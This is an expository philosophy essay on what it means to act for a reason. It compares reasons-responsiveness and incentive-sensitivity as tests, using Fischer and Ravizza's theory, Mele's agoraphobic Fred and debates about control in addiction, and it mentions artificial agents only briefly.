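# Reasons-Responsiveness and Incentive-Sensitivity as Tests of Acting for Reasons, in Humans and Artificial Agents

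## What it means to act for a reason

Roughly, an agent acts for a reason when some consideration in favour of an action moves her to perform it. She can also do what she has reason to do while something else moves her, such as a reward or a habit. The behaviour looks the same either way, so philosophers and scientists ask what she would do if circumstances were different. They test for reasons-responsiveness by asking whether her behaviour would change if her reasons changed, and for incentive-sensitivity by asking whether it would change if the rewards and penalties changed.

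### One act, four explanations

Suppose Nora leaves a bar at ten o'clock. She has promised her partner to be home by half past, and the walk takes half an hour. In one version, she looks at the clock, remembers the promise and goes. In a second, she has forgotten the promise, and a friend who wants her seat offers her £20 to leave. In a third, the bar rings a bell at ten, just like the bell that ended her shifts during the six years she worked in a pub, and she puts her coat on without thinking. In a fourth, a doorman breaking up a fight pushes her into the street.

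The promise gives Nora a reason to leave in all four versions, including those in which she never thinks of it. Philosophers call this a normative reason. *Reasons for Action* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) uses T. M. Scanlon's phrase for it, "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in a certain way. A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which the agent actually acts. When Nora remembers the promise and goes, the promise is both kinds of reason. When she takes the £20, the money is her motivating reason, and the promise is still a normative reason but doesn't motivate her.

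The £20 is an incentive, a reward or penalty that someone has made conditional on what the agent does. The bell is a cue, a feature of the situation that triggers behaviour without itself counting in favour of it. The bell explains why Nora left, but she did not treat it as a reason to leave. (If the bell meant that the last bus was about to go, that fact would count in favour of leaving, and she could act on it.) The push differs from both because Nora does not act at all; her body is moved through the door.

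A person can also have a motivating reason to act when there is no normative reason to do so. Othello kills Desdemona because he thinks she has been unfaithful. She has not, so even by his own standards he has no normative reason to kill her, yet he acts on her supposed infidelity. A full explanation of the killing would also cite his belief that she was unfaithful, but when he deliberates, he weighs the supposed infidelity itself, not his belief about it.

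What happens in the cases of the money, the bell and the push accords with Nora's reason to leave, but she does not leave for that reason. The encyclopedia's example is a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a sugar tax. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but she introduces it because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes a harder case from Julia Markovits. A man runs into a burning house, and his motivating reason is that he can help a trapped child escape, but he cares about this only because he expects praise and a reward. He acts on the fact that makes the rescue right, yet seems to miss why it matters. Some philosophers conclude that acting for a normative reason also takes the right kind of concern, here a desire to save the child for the child's own sake. Others require a kind of knowledge,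 such as knowing that the consideration is a reason or knowing how to treat it as one. Similarly, if Nora's partner paid her £20 for every promise she kept, she might leave thinking only of the promise, even though she cared about keeping it only for the money. In such cases, asking people what they had in mind will not distinguish the role of the reason from that of the incentive.

### What makes a reason the agent's own

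The best-known account of acting for a reason is causal. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that an agent acts for a reason when a desire and a belief together make sense of the action and also cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives an example that shows why he required causation. Larry goes to the barber. He wants a haircut, but he also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes he can get one there. Either desire would make sense of the trip. If he went for the haircut, Davidson thought, this could be true only because his desire for a haircut, with its matching belief, caused him to go.

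Causation alone is not enough to make a movement an action done for a reason, and Davidson himself gave a counterexample. A climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His desire and belief have caused the movement that they would justify, but he has not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, in which the right mental states cause the right movement in the wrong way.

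Philosophers have proposed several repairs. Some require that the intention be the immediate cause of the movement. Harry Frankfurt held that the test is whether the agent guides the movement while it is under way, whatever came before it. Others require the movement to be sensitive to conditions. A climber who was dropping his companion on purpose would move his hands differently if the rope were sticky, and would change course if he noticed that a safety latch fastened the rope to his hips. The unnerved climber would do neither. None of these repairs has ended the debate, and Davidson doubted that anyone could give a complete analysis. But if sensitivity is required, the evidence that a climber let go on purpose includes what he would have done under other conditions, such as with a sticky rope.

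Another objection to the causal account is that it leaves out the agent's point of view. Warren Quinn imagined a man with a brute disposition to turn on radios, who sees nothing to be said for turning them on. He has something like a desire, and it causes what he does, yet he hardly seems to act for a reason. Schlosser's *Taking Something as a Reason for Action* bases its account on the agent's point of view. He argues that an agent can desire something without judging it desirable, and the reverse, so her reasons are the things she takes as justifying what she does.

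On his account, Nora takes her promise as a reason to leave if she believes she promised, this belief disposes her to leave, and she is aware that it does. She must also be disposed to mention the promise if she has to explain or justify leaving, and this disposition must be a cause, by a non-deviant route, of the belief's disposing her to leave. To act for the reason, she must also form an intention to leave because of all this, and the intention must cause and guide her leaving.

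The last of those conditions matters most, because people can readily offer respectable reasons that had no influence on them. Schlosser allows that someone may cite a consideration only because she knows it is socially acceptable. On his account, she acts for that consideration only if her readiness to cite it helps to explain what she does. Some habits also meet this condition. A man who locks his front door without thinking still acts for a reason if his readiness to explain why people lock doors helps to sustain the habit. Nora's response to the bell does not meet the condition, because nothing she would say about her promise plays any part in that response. A drawback of the account is that a creature that cannot discuss or reflect on its actions at all would seem to take nothing as a reason, however intelligently it behaves.

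In *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures*, an interview with Mölder (2025), the philosopher Emma Borg makes a similar distinction about mental shortcuts. She says they fall outside what she calls the space of reasons if they are habits that make no appeal to reasons, but that using them can be perfectly rational if they are rules of thumb that take a little evidence into account. She also claims, more broadly, that adult humans typically act for the reasons they have, and that notions such as praise, blame and responsibility depend on this.

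Christine Korsgaard requires more than Schlosser does. In her view, a person acts for a reason only if they recognise a consideration as a reason and that recognition moves them. Philosophers call this the guidance condition. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), she argues that the empiricist tradition cannot explain how the principle of taking the means to one's ends could guide anybody. She imagines a man whose conditioning makes him put a coin in a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a drink. If conditioning had instead made him put the coin in a drinks machine, his behaviour would be correct, but he would be no more rational.

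Korsgaard (2009), in *The Activity of Reason*, traces acting for a reason to a kind of self-consciousness. She thinks other animals perceive things as already calling for a response, such as food to eat or a predator to avoid. Human beings notice that a perception or desire is inclining them to act. This gives them a "reflective distance" from it, so they have to decide whether to act on it. On her view, a reason is a ground of action that the agent has endorsed.

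Critics, including Peter Railton, reply that the recognition might itself be a product of conditioning. If so, the agent would need to recognise a reason for recognising the first reason, and so on without end. Korsgaard answers that some principles are constitutive of acting, so anyone who acts at all already follows them. This stops the regress, but it also implies that a person can actively follow a principle without first recognising a reason to follow it. It is then unclear why acting for ordinary reasons should require that recognition. The regress looks like a serious problem for the guidance condition if the condition is meant to apply to every action done for a reason. The condition is much easier to accept as a description of what people do when they stop and think.

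### The two tests

These accounts locate the difference in causes, dispositions or acts of recognition, which nobody can observe directly. An observer can, however, vary the situation and see how the agent's behavior changes. Some philosophers go further and hold that the difference consists in the resulting pattern of behavior. Suppose that asparagus is both delicious and healthy, and Mary eats some. If she would still have eaten it if it were not delicious, but would not have eaten it if it were not healthy, then her reason was that it is healthy. On this teleological view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts with Davidson's, such facts about what she would have done rest on the purposes of the action and need no support from causal relations between mental states and movements.

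The reasons test generalises the question about Mary: if the cues and rewards were the same but the agent had sufficient reason to do something else, would she recognise that reason and act on it? An agent disposed to do so is reasons-responsive. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza made a version of this disposition central to their theory of moral responsibility. Reasons-responsiveness comes in degrees, and Burdman (2021), writing about addiction, defines an agent's degree of control as the degree to which she would respond to sufficient reasons to do otherwise, including reasons that are not actually present.

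Under the incentive test, a behaviour is incentive-sensitive if changing the reward or penalty that depends on it, while holding the other considerations steady, would change the behaviour. The test does not require the agent to recognise reasons, so an experimenter can apply it to a rat or a computer program as easily as to a person.

The four versions of Nora's departure come out differently under these changes:

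| What explains her leaving | Her partner releases her from the promise | The money on offer changes | No bell rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The promise | She stays | She leaves despite a small bribe to stay; a very large one might keep her | She leaves |
| The £20 | She leaves | She stays if her friend withdraws the offer | She leaves |
| The bell | She leaves | She probably leaves, unless the offer makes her stop and think | She stays |
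| The push | She ends up outside | She ends up outside | She ends up outside |

Real cases can be less clear than those in the table. If Nora remembers the promise and is also offered the £20, and either would have been enough, then removing one does not change what she does, even if only the promise moved her that night. A single comparison also tells us little about which other reasons she would respond to. The Nora who leaves for money does not respond to a promise she has forgotten, but she might well respond to a phone call about a sick child. Nor does a failure to respond by itself show that she lacks the disposition, since something may have blocked it, as Schlosser notes of the disposition to give reasons.

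Some reasons disappear if the agent is told about them. In Mark Schroeder's example, which Robertson (2019) discusses at length in *Reasons and Practical Possibility*, Nate loves successful surprise parties and hates unsuccessful ones. A surprise party is waiting for him in the next room. That seems to be a reason for him to go in, but telling him about the party would spoil the surprise and remove the reason. Robertson defends the principle that people have only those reasons they could act for against such cases. Whether or not Robertson is right, Nate's failure to respond to the party would not be evidence of a defect in him.

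### Why the contrast is in dispute

An incentive can itself be a reason. Twenty pounds is worth having, so the offer counts in favour of leaving the bar. On this view, Nora responds to a reason if she takes the money, and the incentive test is a version of the reasons test that uses one convenient kind of reason.

Philosophers disagree about what normative reasons are, and so about which incentives count as normative reasons. On desire-based theories, a fact is a reason for someone to act if it helps to explain why the action would get her something she desires, so nearly every incentive that appeals to the agent counts. On value-based theories, the action must serve an end that is actually good, so some incentives don't count. The agent's role can also matter. If a tax would bring profit to the company of the Chancellor's husband, that is no reason for her, as Chancellor, to introduce it,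 however strongly the profit attracts her.

In *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, Holton and Berridge (2014) describe two sides of a debate about addiction. Those who regard addictive drug use as ordinary choice argue that addicts often respond to incentives in the normal way. Most get over their addictions by their mid-thirties, often with little help, and many older addicts stop when the incentives are large and clear enough. Those who regard addiction as a disease point to how self-destructive the behaviour is and to signs of abnormal brain function. The argument for ordinary choice works only if sensitivity to incentives is good evidence of a wider capacity to respond to reasons.

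Sensitivity to incentives may not show that an agent acts for reasons. A reward can change behaviour by strengthening a response through repetition, without the agent ever treating the reward as a consideration. Anyone who shares Korsgaard's view of conditioning will then regard incentive-sensitivity as a poor substitute for reasons-responsiveness, popular because payments are easier to vary than promises. An agent can also respond to reasons without being sensitive to incentives. Some philosophers hold that certain moral reasons silence competing considerations instead of outweighing them. A person who sees a promise this way will ignore a bribe to break it, and will score badly on the incentive test because she is responding to a reason.

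The disagreement seems to depend on how the incentive affects behaviour. Suppose Nora learns, while putting on her coat, that the £20 note is a forgery. If the money was her reason for leaving, she has lost that reason and should sit down again, other things being equal. If years of payment have trained her to get up at the sight of a banknote, the news may make no difference until the training wears off. A change in behaviour after a change in reward is therefore some evidence of reasons-responsiveness, and the evidence is better when the behaviour also changes in response to what the agent learns about the reward.

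Incentive sensitisation, a term easily confused with incentive-sensitivity, is a theory of addiction. It holds that repeated drug use makes the brain's "wanting" system over-react to drugs and to the cues that go with them. A contributor to the Blog of the APA (2025), the American Philosophical Association's site, describes it as a theory of disordered motivation rather than disordered learning, in which the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, strengthens the pull of associations the person has already formed. Incentive-sensitivity, by contrast, is a disposition that almost everyone has, and a person whose "wanting" system over-reacts to drug cues may still respond to a fine or a pay rise.

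Addiction, apathy and machines are the test cases because each calls into question the link between responding to incentives and responding to reasons. Many people with addictions respond to some incentives while continuing to act against reasons they acknowledge. People with apathy, a clinical syndrome of reduced goal-directed activity, can stop responding to reward even though their intellect is intact. Engineers can train a machine to pursue reward without settling whether it acts for reasons.

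## Reasons-responsiveness as recognising reasons and acting on them

Fischer and Ravizza gave the reasons test its most detailed form in their book *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They argued that a person has the control over an act that moral responsibility requires only if the process behind the act is suitably responsive to reasons. Their theory also helps to tell a promise from a bribe or a bell, though that was not its purpose, because it separates recognising a reason to do something else from acting on it, and an agent can fail at either.

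### Holding the mechanism fixed

A man driving a car turns right. He doesn't know that the steering is faulty and that the car would have gone right even if he had tried to turn left. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, uses this case to distinguish two kinds of control. The driver lacks regulative control because he can't make the car go anywhere else. He still has guidance control because he steers it to the right exactly as he would if the steering worked. Fischer holds that responsibility requires only guidance control. Harry Frankfurt's examples involve a similar obstacle to choosing differently. Someone is ready to interfere with the agent's brain if he shows any inclination to make a different choice, but the agent makes the choice this person wants on his own, so nobody interferes.

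A simple version of the reasons test gives the wrong result here. Frankfurt's agent was deliberating normally, but he would have done the same thing even if he had an excellent reason to choose differently, because someone would have interfered. Fischer and Ravizza avoid the problem by testing the process that actually produced the act, which they call the mechanism. They identify its kind, such as ordinary practical reasoning, and ask what the agent would do in other situations where the same kind of mechanism operates and he has sufficient reason to act differently. Situations in which someone directly stimulates his brain don't count, because that is a different kind of mechanism.

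Burdman (2021) explains in *A Pluralistic Account of Degrees of Control in Addiction* that, on their account, the considered judgements of the relevant community can settle what counts as a sufficient reason. Burdman also requires the agent to react because she appreciates the reason. So if the bell got Nora out of the bar on the night her child fell ill, she would not have responded to the illness.

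Reasons-responsiveness combines receptivity, which is recognising reasons, with reactivity, which is acting on the reasons recognised. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, use the writer Andrew Solomon's description of his own depression to illustrate how someone can recognise a reason without being able to act on it. Solomon lay in bed, unable to get up and take a shower, and wept because his inability seemed to him "so idiotic", which suggests that he saw a reason to take one. By contrast, a drinker who denies that his drinking harms anyone fails to recognise a reason to stop, but might well act on it if he did.

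Fischer and Ravizza require the mechanism to be the agent's own as well as responsive to reasons, because hypnosis or secret brain stimulation could give someone a mechanism that responds well to reasons. An agent makes the mechanism her own by coming to see herself, on good evidence, as the source of what she does and as a fair target for attitudes such as gratitude and resentment.

### Strong, weak and moderate responsiveness

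Fischer and Ravizza define their standards in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. A world is close to ours if it differs only in minor respects. An agent's mechanism is strongly reasons-responsive if she does otherwise in the closest world where the mechanism operates and she has sufficient reason to do otherwise. It is weakly reasons-responsive if she does otherwise in at least one world that meets those conditions, however remote.

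The strong standard is too demanding as a condition of responsibility. Coates and Swenson imagine Thomas, who has promised to collect a friend from the airport. He knows he ought to go, but he stays at home to watch a favourite film. The closest world in which Thomas has sufficient reason to go is the actual one, and he doesn't go, so he is not strongly responsive. If responsibility required strong responsiveness, people who ignored a sufficient reason would escape blame because they had ignored it.

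The weak standard counts too many agents as reasons-responsive. Fischer and Ravizza imagine someone who would not buy a basketball ticket at $1,000 but would buy it at $1,001. He reacts in one situation where he has a reason not to buy, but nobody would conclude that he understands why the price matters. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* notes that they call this the "problem of strange patterns", and discusses a shoplifter who meets the weak standard without seeming responsible. Adding more reactions of the same sort would not help. Michael McKenna (2005), in *Reasons Reactivity and Incompatibilist Intuitions*, describes Edwina, whose willingness to help a man depends on whether he is wearing a Yankees cap, has just been singing a Beatles song or smells of garlic. She responds to several features of the situation, but responding to all of them is as perverse as responding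 to any one.

Fischer and Ravizza adopt a standard called moderate responsiveness, which requires more of an agent in recognising reasons than in acting on them. She must be regularly receptive, which means that she would recognise reasons, some of them moral, in "an understandable pattern". They suggest imagining a sane and reasonable interviewer who knows what she values and believes, and asking whether the pattern would make sense to that person. But she need be only weakly reactive, which means that there is at least one possible situation in which she would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise.

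Suppose Nora has made no promise tonight and stays in the bar at ten because she is enjoying the conversation. Now imagine ten situations in which she has sufficient reason to leave, ordered from most to least similar to the actual evening. In the most similar, she remembers an early shift. In less similar ones, a friend is stranded at the station or her child is ill, and in the least similar, the building is on fire. The table gives four ways the mechanism behind her staying might work.

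| The mechanism | Reasons she recognises | Reasons she acts on | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-headed deliberation | 10 | 9, including the early shift | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deliberation with little self-control | 9, in an understandable pattern | 1, the fire | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deliberation with a bizarre gap in understanding | 1, the stranded friend, and only if he phones on a Tuesday | 1, the same | No | No | Yes |
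| Deliberation that never moves her | 9, in an understandable pattern | 0 | No | No | No |

The Nora with little self-control would knowingly ignore eight sufficient reasons to leave, yet she still meets Fischer and Ravizza's standard for responsibility. They don't specify how many reasons an agent must recognise to be regularly receptive, because what matters is whether the pattern of recognition makes sense. A Nora who noticed every reason involving other people and none involving her job would be easier to understand than one who noticed eight of the ten at random.

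The three standards are also not strictly ordered from weak to strong. If Nora would recognise the early shift as a reason to leave and act on it, but would recognise none of the other nine reasons, she would technically meet the definition of strong responsiveness. She would still fail the moderate standard, which requires a pattern of recognising reasons rather than a single case.

### Why one reaction is supposed to be enough

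Fischer and Ravizza justify the low standard for reactivity by claiming that "reactivity is all of a piece". They argue that if an agent acting on a certain kind of mechanism would react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise, that kind of mechanism can react to any such reason, including the one she actually had and ignored.

Receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, has to be checked across a range of reasons, because learning to see one sort does not teach a person to see the others. Coates and Swenson describe Tara, who chooses wine by attending to tannins and terroir, and Jared, who misses considerations of etiquette because he grew up in a home that paid little attention to manners. Jared is no worse than other people at recognising reasons in general. Acting on recognised reasons looks more like a single ability that serves every sort of reason, so acting on one reason is enough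 to show that a person has it.

The claim covers what the mechanism can do, but not how easily it does it. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, accepts that someone able to respond to every reason might still find it very hard to do so on a given occasion. The claim is also partly psychological, so evidence could count against it. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) argues that psychopathy reveals at least two subsystems behind receptivity, and that reactivity divides in the same way. If reactivity does divide, a man who would stop for fear of prison might be unable to stop for the sake of his victim.

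Much of the value of the incentive test depends on this claim. Coates and Swenson's second character, Marcia, also fails to collect a friend from the airport, in her case because depression keeps her on the couch. They think she would leave her apartment if a credible caller told her that an hour's absence would win her $1,000,000. If reactivity is all of a piece, her response to the money shows that she could have got up to keep her promise, and an experimenter could establish anyone's reactivity to every kind of reason with one large enough payment. If it isn't, her response shows that she reacts to very large payments, and leaves open what a promise could do. Either way, the payment tests very little of her receptivity. (The weak standard asks for so little that some philosophers think language models already meet it.)

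### The man who would leave only for a fire

Alfred Mele objects to the theory with the case of Fred, which Fischer and Ravizza (2000) discuss in *Replies*. Fred has agoraphobia so severe that he has not left his house for ten years, despite his family's persuasion and many offers of incentives. He misses his daughter's wedding. But Fred is even more afraid of raging fires than of going outside, and if his house had been on fire that day, he would have left it and gone on to the wedding. He understands why he should attend, so he is regularly receptive to reasons, and leaving because of the fire would be the one reaction that the theory requires. His staying at home therefore came from a moderately responsive mechanism, according to the theory. Mele finds it hard to believe that Fred is responsible for missing the wedding if he is not responsible for having agoraphobia.

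Fischer and Ravizza accept the result and try to make it less surprising. They distinguish responsibility from blameworthiness: a responsible agent is a candidate for attitudes such as resentment, but it may still be wrong to resent him. They say Fred is responsible for staying at home, but they would not be inclined to blame him. They contrast him with people who have no control at all, such as someone whose urges are truly irresistible or someone whose movements a manipulator controls by stimulating the brain. Fred's urge is strong, but they think he could resist it. In their view, a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any, so Fred's could have responded even to the wedding.

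Fischer and Ravizza are right that Fred differs from a marionette, but it is much less clear that the fire shows he could have gone to the wedding. Fred leaves the burning house because he fears the fire more than he fears going outside, and a man can have both fears and still be unable to act on a calmer motive. Ten years of failed persuasion and incentives are better evidence of whether he could have left for a wedding than a single imagined fire. Separating responsibility from blame does not resolve the doubt, which is about whether Fred had the power that Fischer and Ravizza attribute to him.

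McKenna proposes requiring more reactivity, though still less reactivity than receptivity. Reacting to a reason in one remote scenario would no longer be enough, but an agent would not have to act on nearly every reason she recognises. Mele pointed out to him that it would be hard to specify how much less reactivity to require. McKenna suggests that Fischer and Ravizza could set the level just high enough to exclude the problem cases. That would give the right result for Fred, but the standard could not then explain our verdicts on such cases, because we would have used those verdicts to set it.

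McKenna also mentions a proposal by Ishtiyaque Haji that seems more promising. Haji suggests keeping the reason the same and changing the agent's background beliefs. For Fred, we would ask whether he would go to the wedding if he believed, say, that the streets would be empty or that a doctor would travel with him. These questions test his reactivity to the reason he actually had, whereas asking what he would do in a fire does not.

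Fischer has since become less attached to the original standard. In his 2006 reply he says he could accept a stronger reactivity condition, with "spheres of responsiveness" around the actual situation. A reaction found only in the outer spheres, like Fred's to the fire, would not necessarily be enough for responsibility. He admits that the borders of the spheres may be hard to draw. By 2010 he said he could, if necessary, drop the claim that reactivity is all of a piece and keep his main conclusions, including that people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* argues for a bigger change, under which responsibility requires a much stronger "regular reasons-responsiveness".

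The conclusions Fischer most wants to protect, about responsibility and determinism, do not depend on the claim. But without it, an observer has no basis for inferring from one reaction what an agent could do in response to other reasons.

### Control as a matter of degree

Fred is a difficult case for any theory on which a person either has control or lacks it. Burdman avoids this problem by treating control as a matter of degree. He imagines Mark, an occasional drinker, and John, who has severe alcoholism, getting drunk on beer on the same night. An onlooker would see no difference between them. Both would presumably stop if they believed that one more bottle would kill them at once, or that an H-bomb would destroy a neighbouring town if they kept drinking. So John has some control over his drinking. But a much wider range of reasons would stop Mark, and on Burdman's account Mark's greater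 control consists in this wider range.

The same comparison distinguishes addiction from habit and from strong motivation. In Burdman's examples, Martha makes the same breakfast the same way every morning and dislikes interruptions, and Maia studies medicine for long hours and is hard to distract. Both would still change course for a wide range of reasons.

There are at least two ways to turn this idea into a measure. Manuel Vargas uses the proportion of relevantly similar worlds in which the agent responds to a sufficient reason. Coates and Swenson use the distance to the nearest world in which she does. On their view, Marcia is less to blame than Thomas because only something like a fire or a large sum of money would get her off the couch, whereas Thomas would have gone to the airport if he had felt a little less lazy or something else had been on television. They say that when we call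 it harder for Marcia to keep her promise, we mean that this distance is greater for her.

These measures can give different results. If Nora would leave the bar only for the early shift, she does very well on distance but responds to only one reason in ten. If she would ignore the early shift but leave for the other nine reasons, she does very well on proportion and slightly worse on distance. She seems to have far more control in the second case, which counts in favour of proportion. But there is no fixed list of possible worlds, so anyone calculating a proportion must first decide which worlds to include and how to weight them. Burdman grants that both measures need more work, and argues that a rough idea of degrees is enough for thinking about addiction.

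Receptivity also comes in degrees. Coates and Swenson compare two shop robbers, Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37. Either would have held back if they had learned that the shop had security cameras, so they seem equally reactive. Coates and Swenson argue that Alexandra is less to blame, mainly because she does not yet grasp moral reasons as fully as an adult does. A measure that counted only reactions to cameras, fines or payments would miss this difference.

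Burdman holds that how much control an agent has at a given moment depends on her capacities and on the opportunities her circumstances give her to use them. Friends who make it unpleasant to refuse a drink can reduce her control, and onlookers whose disapproval she fears can increase it. He compares the process that leads to action to a ping-pong ball rolling across a surface while air currents, which stand for the agent's desires, beliefs and judgements, push it in different directions. In addiction, the surface tilts towards taking the drug. The currents can still send the ball the other way, but it ends up on the low side more often than it otherwise would. He thinks the tilt may have different causes in different people, including intense cravings, frequent cravings and drug cues that capture attention.

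Burdman holds that a man who would stop drinking only to avoid immediate death has very little control, which is really different from having none. One might object that this is too little to count as control. Burdman replies that courts and moral critics may well need a threshold, and that their purposes determine where to put it. Fred too seems to have very little control rather than none.

A harder case is the recovering addict who always manages to abstain, but only with tremendous effort. If we measure her control by counting the reasons she responds to, she has a great deal of it, though most people would say that something is still wrong. Burdman answers that her success marks a real difference from someone who is still using. He adds that if she stays home from a party because she knows she would drink there, the fact that she would drink shows one way in which she is less responsive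 than other people. This answers the problem for addicts who avoid temptation, but it helps less with those who face temptation and resist it, because the test considers only what an agent would do, not how hard it would be for her.

### Which mechanism, and how anyone could tell

These verdicts all depend on what the tester holds fixed. Fischer says that by "mechanism" he means little more than "way", and he relies on our intuitions about clear cases of the same mechanism and of different ones. Those intuitions are clear when someone stimulates the agent's brain, but not in Fred's case. If we describe his mechanism as practical reasoning, it responds to a great many reasons, since practical reasoning leads people to leave their houses every day. If we describe it as practical reasoning under severe agoraphobia, it may respond only to fires. And if panic at a fire is itself a different way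 of coming to act, then his mechanism responds to no reasons, and he is not even weakly reactive. Mele stipulates that Fred leaves by the right sort of causal sequence.

The comparison of Marcia with Thomas has the same weakness. Coates and Swenson hold fixed Marcia's "depressed practical reasoning", so worlds in which she is less depressed do not count. For Thomas they hold fixed only practical reasoning, which allows him to feel a little less lazy. The nearest world in which Marcia keeps her promise might be as close as his if she could be a little less depressed, or his might be as distant as hers if he had to stay exactly as lazy as he was. It may be correct to treat depression and laziness differently, but the reason has to come from outside the test. McKenna has sketched one possible reason, based on how morally competent people interpret each other's actions as showing good or ill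 will.

Other philosophers, including Dana Nelkin and Vargas, apply the test to the agent instead of the mechanism. They don't need to divide her mind into mechanisms, but Frankfurt's examples become difficult again, because an agent with a meddler ready to intervene could not have done anything else. Burdman stays neutral but sees one advantage in mechanisms. If different mechanisms produce a person's actions on different occasions, that would explain why she can seem much more responsive to reasons at work than in a bar.

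Even when everyone agrees about the mechanism, we can infer its responsiveness from behaviour only indirectly, because most of the situations that define the disposition never happen. Henden makes a related point in *Addiction, Compulsion, and Weakness of the Will*, saying that capacities show themselves in "whole rafts of possibilities" and not in single ones. Saying that someone cannot resist cocaine means that she would fail to respond to good reasons across many slightly different circumstances, so a single relapse or refusal does not establish whether she can resist.

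An agent's behaviour can also make them seem worse or better at recognising reasons than they are. If Fischer's driver had tried to turn left, the car would still have gone right, and an onlooker might have concluded that he ignored the signpost, when only the steering was at fault. An onlooker who saw the ticket buyer refuse to pay $1,000 might think he judged prices sensibly, and would learn otherwise only by seeing him pay $1,001.

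How a person responds to other reasons on other occasions is evidence about her original act only if the same mechanism operated both times. Testing her can itself change the mechanism, because an unusual offer may make her deliberate about something she normally does without thinking. This matters for interpreting the evidence that people with addictions will often give up drugs for modest payments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility* cites that evidence against the idea that their desires are irresistible.

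## Whether responding to incentives shows control in addiction

### The policeman at the elbow

*The Insanity Defense in the District of Columbia* explains that by the end of the nineteenth century, English and American criminal courts had two tests for deciding whether to hold an offender liable. The M'Naghten rule asked whether the offender could tell right from wrong. The "irresistible impulse" test asked whether a force he could not control had caused his act. Courts cannot directly observe whether someone could have resisted an impulse, so some have asked whether he would have committed the crime with a policeman standing at his elbow. If he would have held back, the impulse was not irresistible. As recently as 2001, the defendant in *People of MI v Damon Andrew Jackson* claimed that his trial judge had used this question in place of the statutory test for insanity. The Michigan Court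 of Appeals upheld his conviction.

The policeman makes a distant, uncertain penalty immediate and almost certain, and leaves the offender's other reasons much as they were, so the question is an incentive test. It is about as lenient as the weak standard of reasons-responsiveness, since one reaction in one imagined situation is enough to show control.

Satel and Lilienfeld (2014), in *Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy*, describe a real case that resembles the test. A court in Austin, Texas, fined Leroy Powell $20 for public drunkenness in 1966. On appeal, his lawyer argued that Powell had a disease, chronic alcoholism, and a psychiatrist testified that he was "powerless not to drink". Powell then told the court that he had taken one drink at eight that morning and stopped, because he was due at the hearing and knew that if he kept drinking he would pass out or be picked up by the police.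 The judge let the conviction stand. Powell could evidently stop after one drink on the day of his trial, but it is much less clear what this shows about his control on the day of his arrest.

The psychologist Gene Heyman builds the same idea into a definition, on which behaviour is voluntary if its consequences can change it. A small payment can stop someone winking, but no payment will stop her blinking at a puff of air, even though the eyelid may move in the same way. By this criterion, evidence that drugs alter the brain does not show that drug use is involuntary, because, as Heyman (2013) points out in *Addiction and Choice*, all behaviour has a biological basis, including voluntary acts. But a rat's lever-pressing also counts as voluntary if food can change how often the rat presses. Someone could therefore accept that addictive behaviour is voluntary in Heyman's sense and still doubt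 that the person is responding to reasons.

### Pickard's case against irresistible desire

Hanna Pickard, a philosopher who has also worked as a therapist, argues that people with addictions keep the ability to do otherwise. She reasons that if their desire for drugs were irresistible, they would act on it whatever the consequences, but they use drugs less, or not at all, when the consequences change. In a 2017 interview with Meghan Winsby, she treated responsiveness to incentives and reasons-responsiveness as the same thing, the first term being common among psychologists and the second among philosophers.

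In 2012 Pickard had also offered a purely conceptual argument. To buy heroin, a person has to find cash, phone a dealer and travel across town. This planned behaviour looks like action, and she held that nothing counts as an action unless the agent could have refrained from it. So either the desire for heroin is resistible, or the planned behaviour is no more an action than a reflex is.

Di Nucci, in *Addiction, Compulsion, and Agency*, makes two objections to Pickard. First, on the causal theory that descends from Davidson, a movement is an action if the right mental states cause it in the right way, whether or not the agent could have refrained, so an irresistible desire could produce actions. Second, even if an action requires the ability to refrain, as Pickard's definition says, someone buying heroin may be able to refrain from everything she does except getting the drug. If she drives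 through the centre of town when she could have taken the ring road, her drive counts as an action, but taking the ring road would not have meant resisting heroin.

Di Nucci's second objection seems decisive against the dilemma, but it doesn't affect the argument from incentives, which depends on evidence that people sometimes don't go to the dealer at all.

Pickard (2024), in *Craving for drugs*, gives a more careful account of what an irresistible desire would be. Drug use would have to persist no matter what, and desire would have to explain it. She thinks these two conditions are in tension. Suppose a man with severe alcoholism is about to drink his first glass of vodka of the day when a bartender he trusts warns him about it. In one version, the bartender says the glass contains only poison. In another, the odds are nine to one that it holds vodka rather than poison. In a third, it holds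 nine parts vodka to one part poison, enough to make him sick but not to kill him. His craving is the same in all three. Pickard predicts that nobody who wants to live would drink in the first version, but that some people would drink in each of the others, depending on the odds and the dose. When a desire explains an action, a belief about how to satisfy that desire also helps explain it, so a change of belief can change the action.

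The glass of pure poison is weaker evidence than the other two glasses, for the same reason that Di Nucci's ring road example is. A man can refuse the pure poison without resisting his desire for vodka, since the glass contains none, but to refuse the mixture he has to resist that desire, because drinking it would satisfy his craving. Pickard's argument therefore depends on her prediction that enough poison in the vodka would stop anyone. She accepts that this is an empirical matter, but the prediction is hard to doubt.

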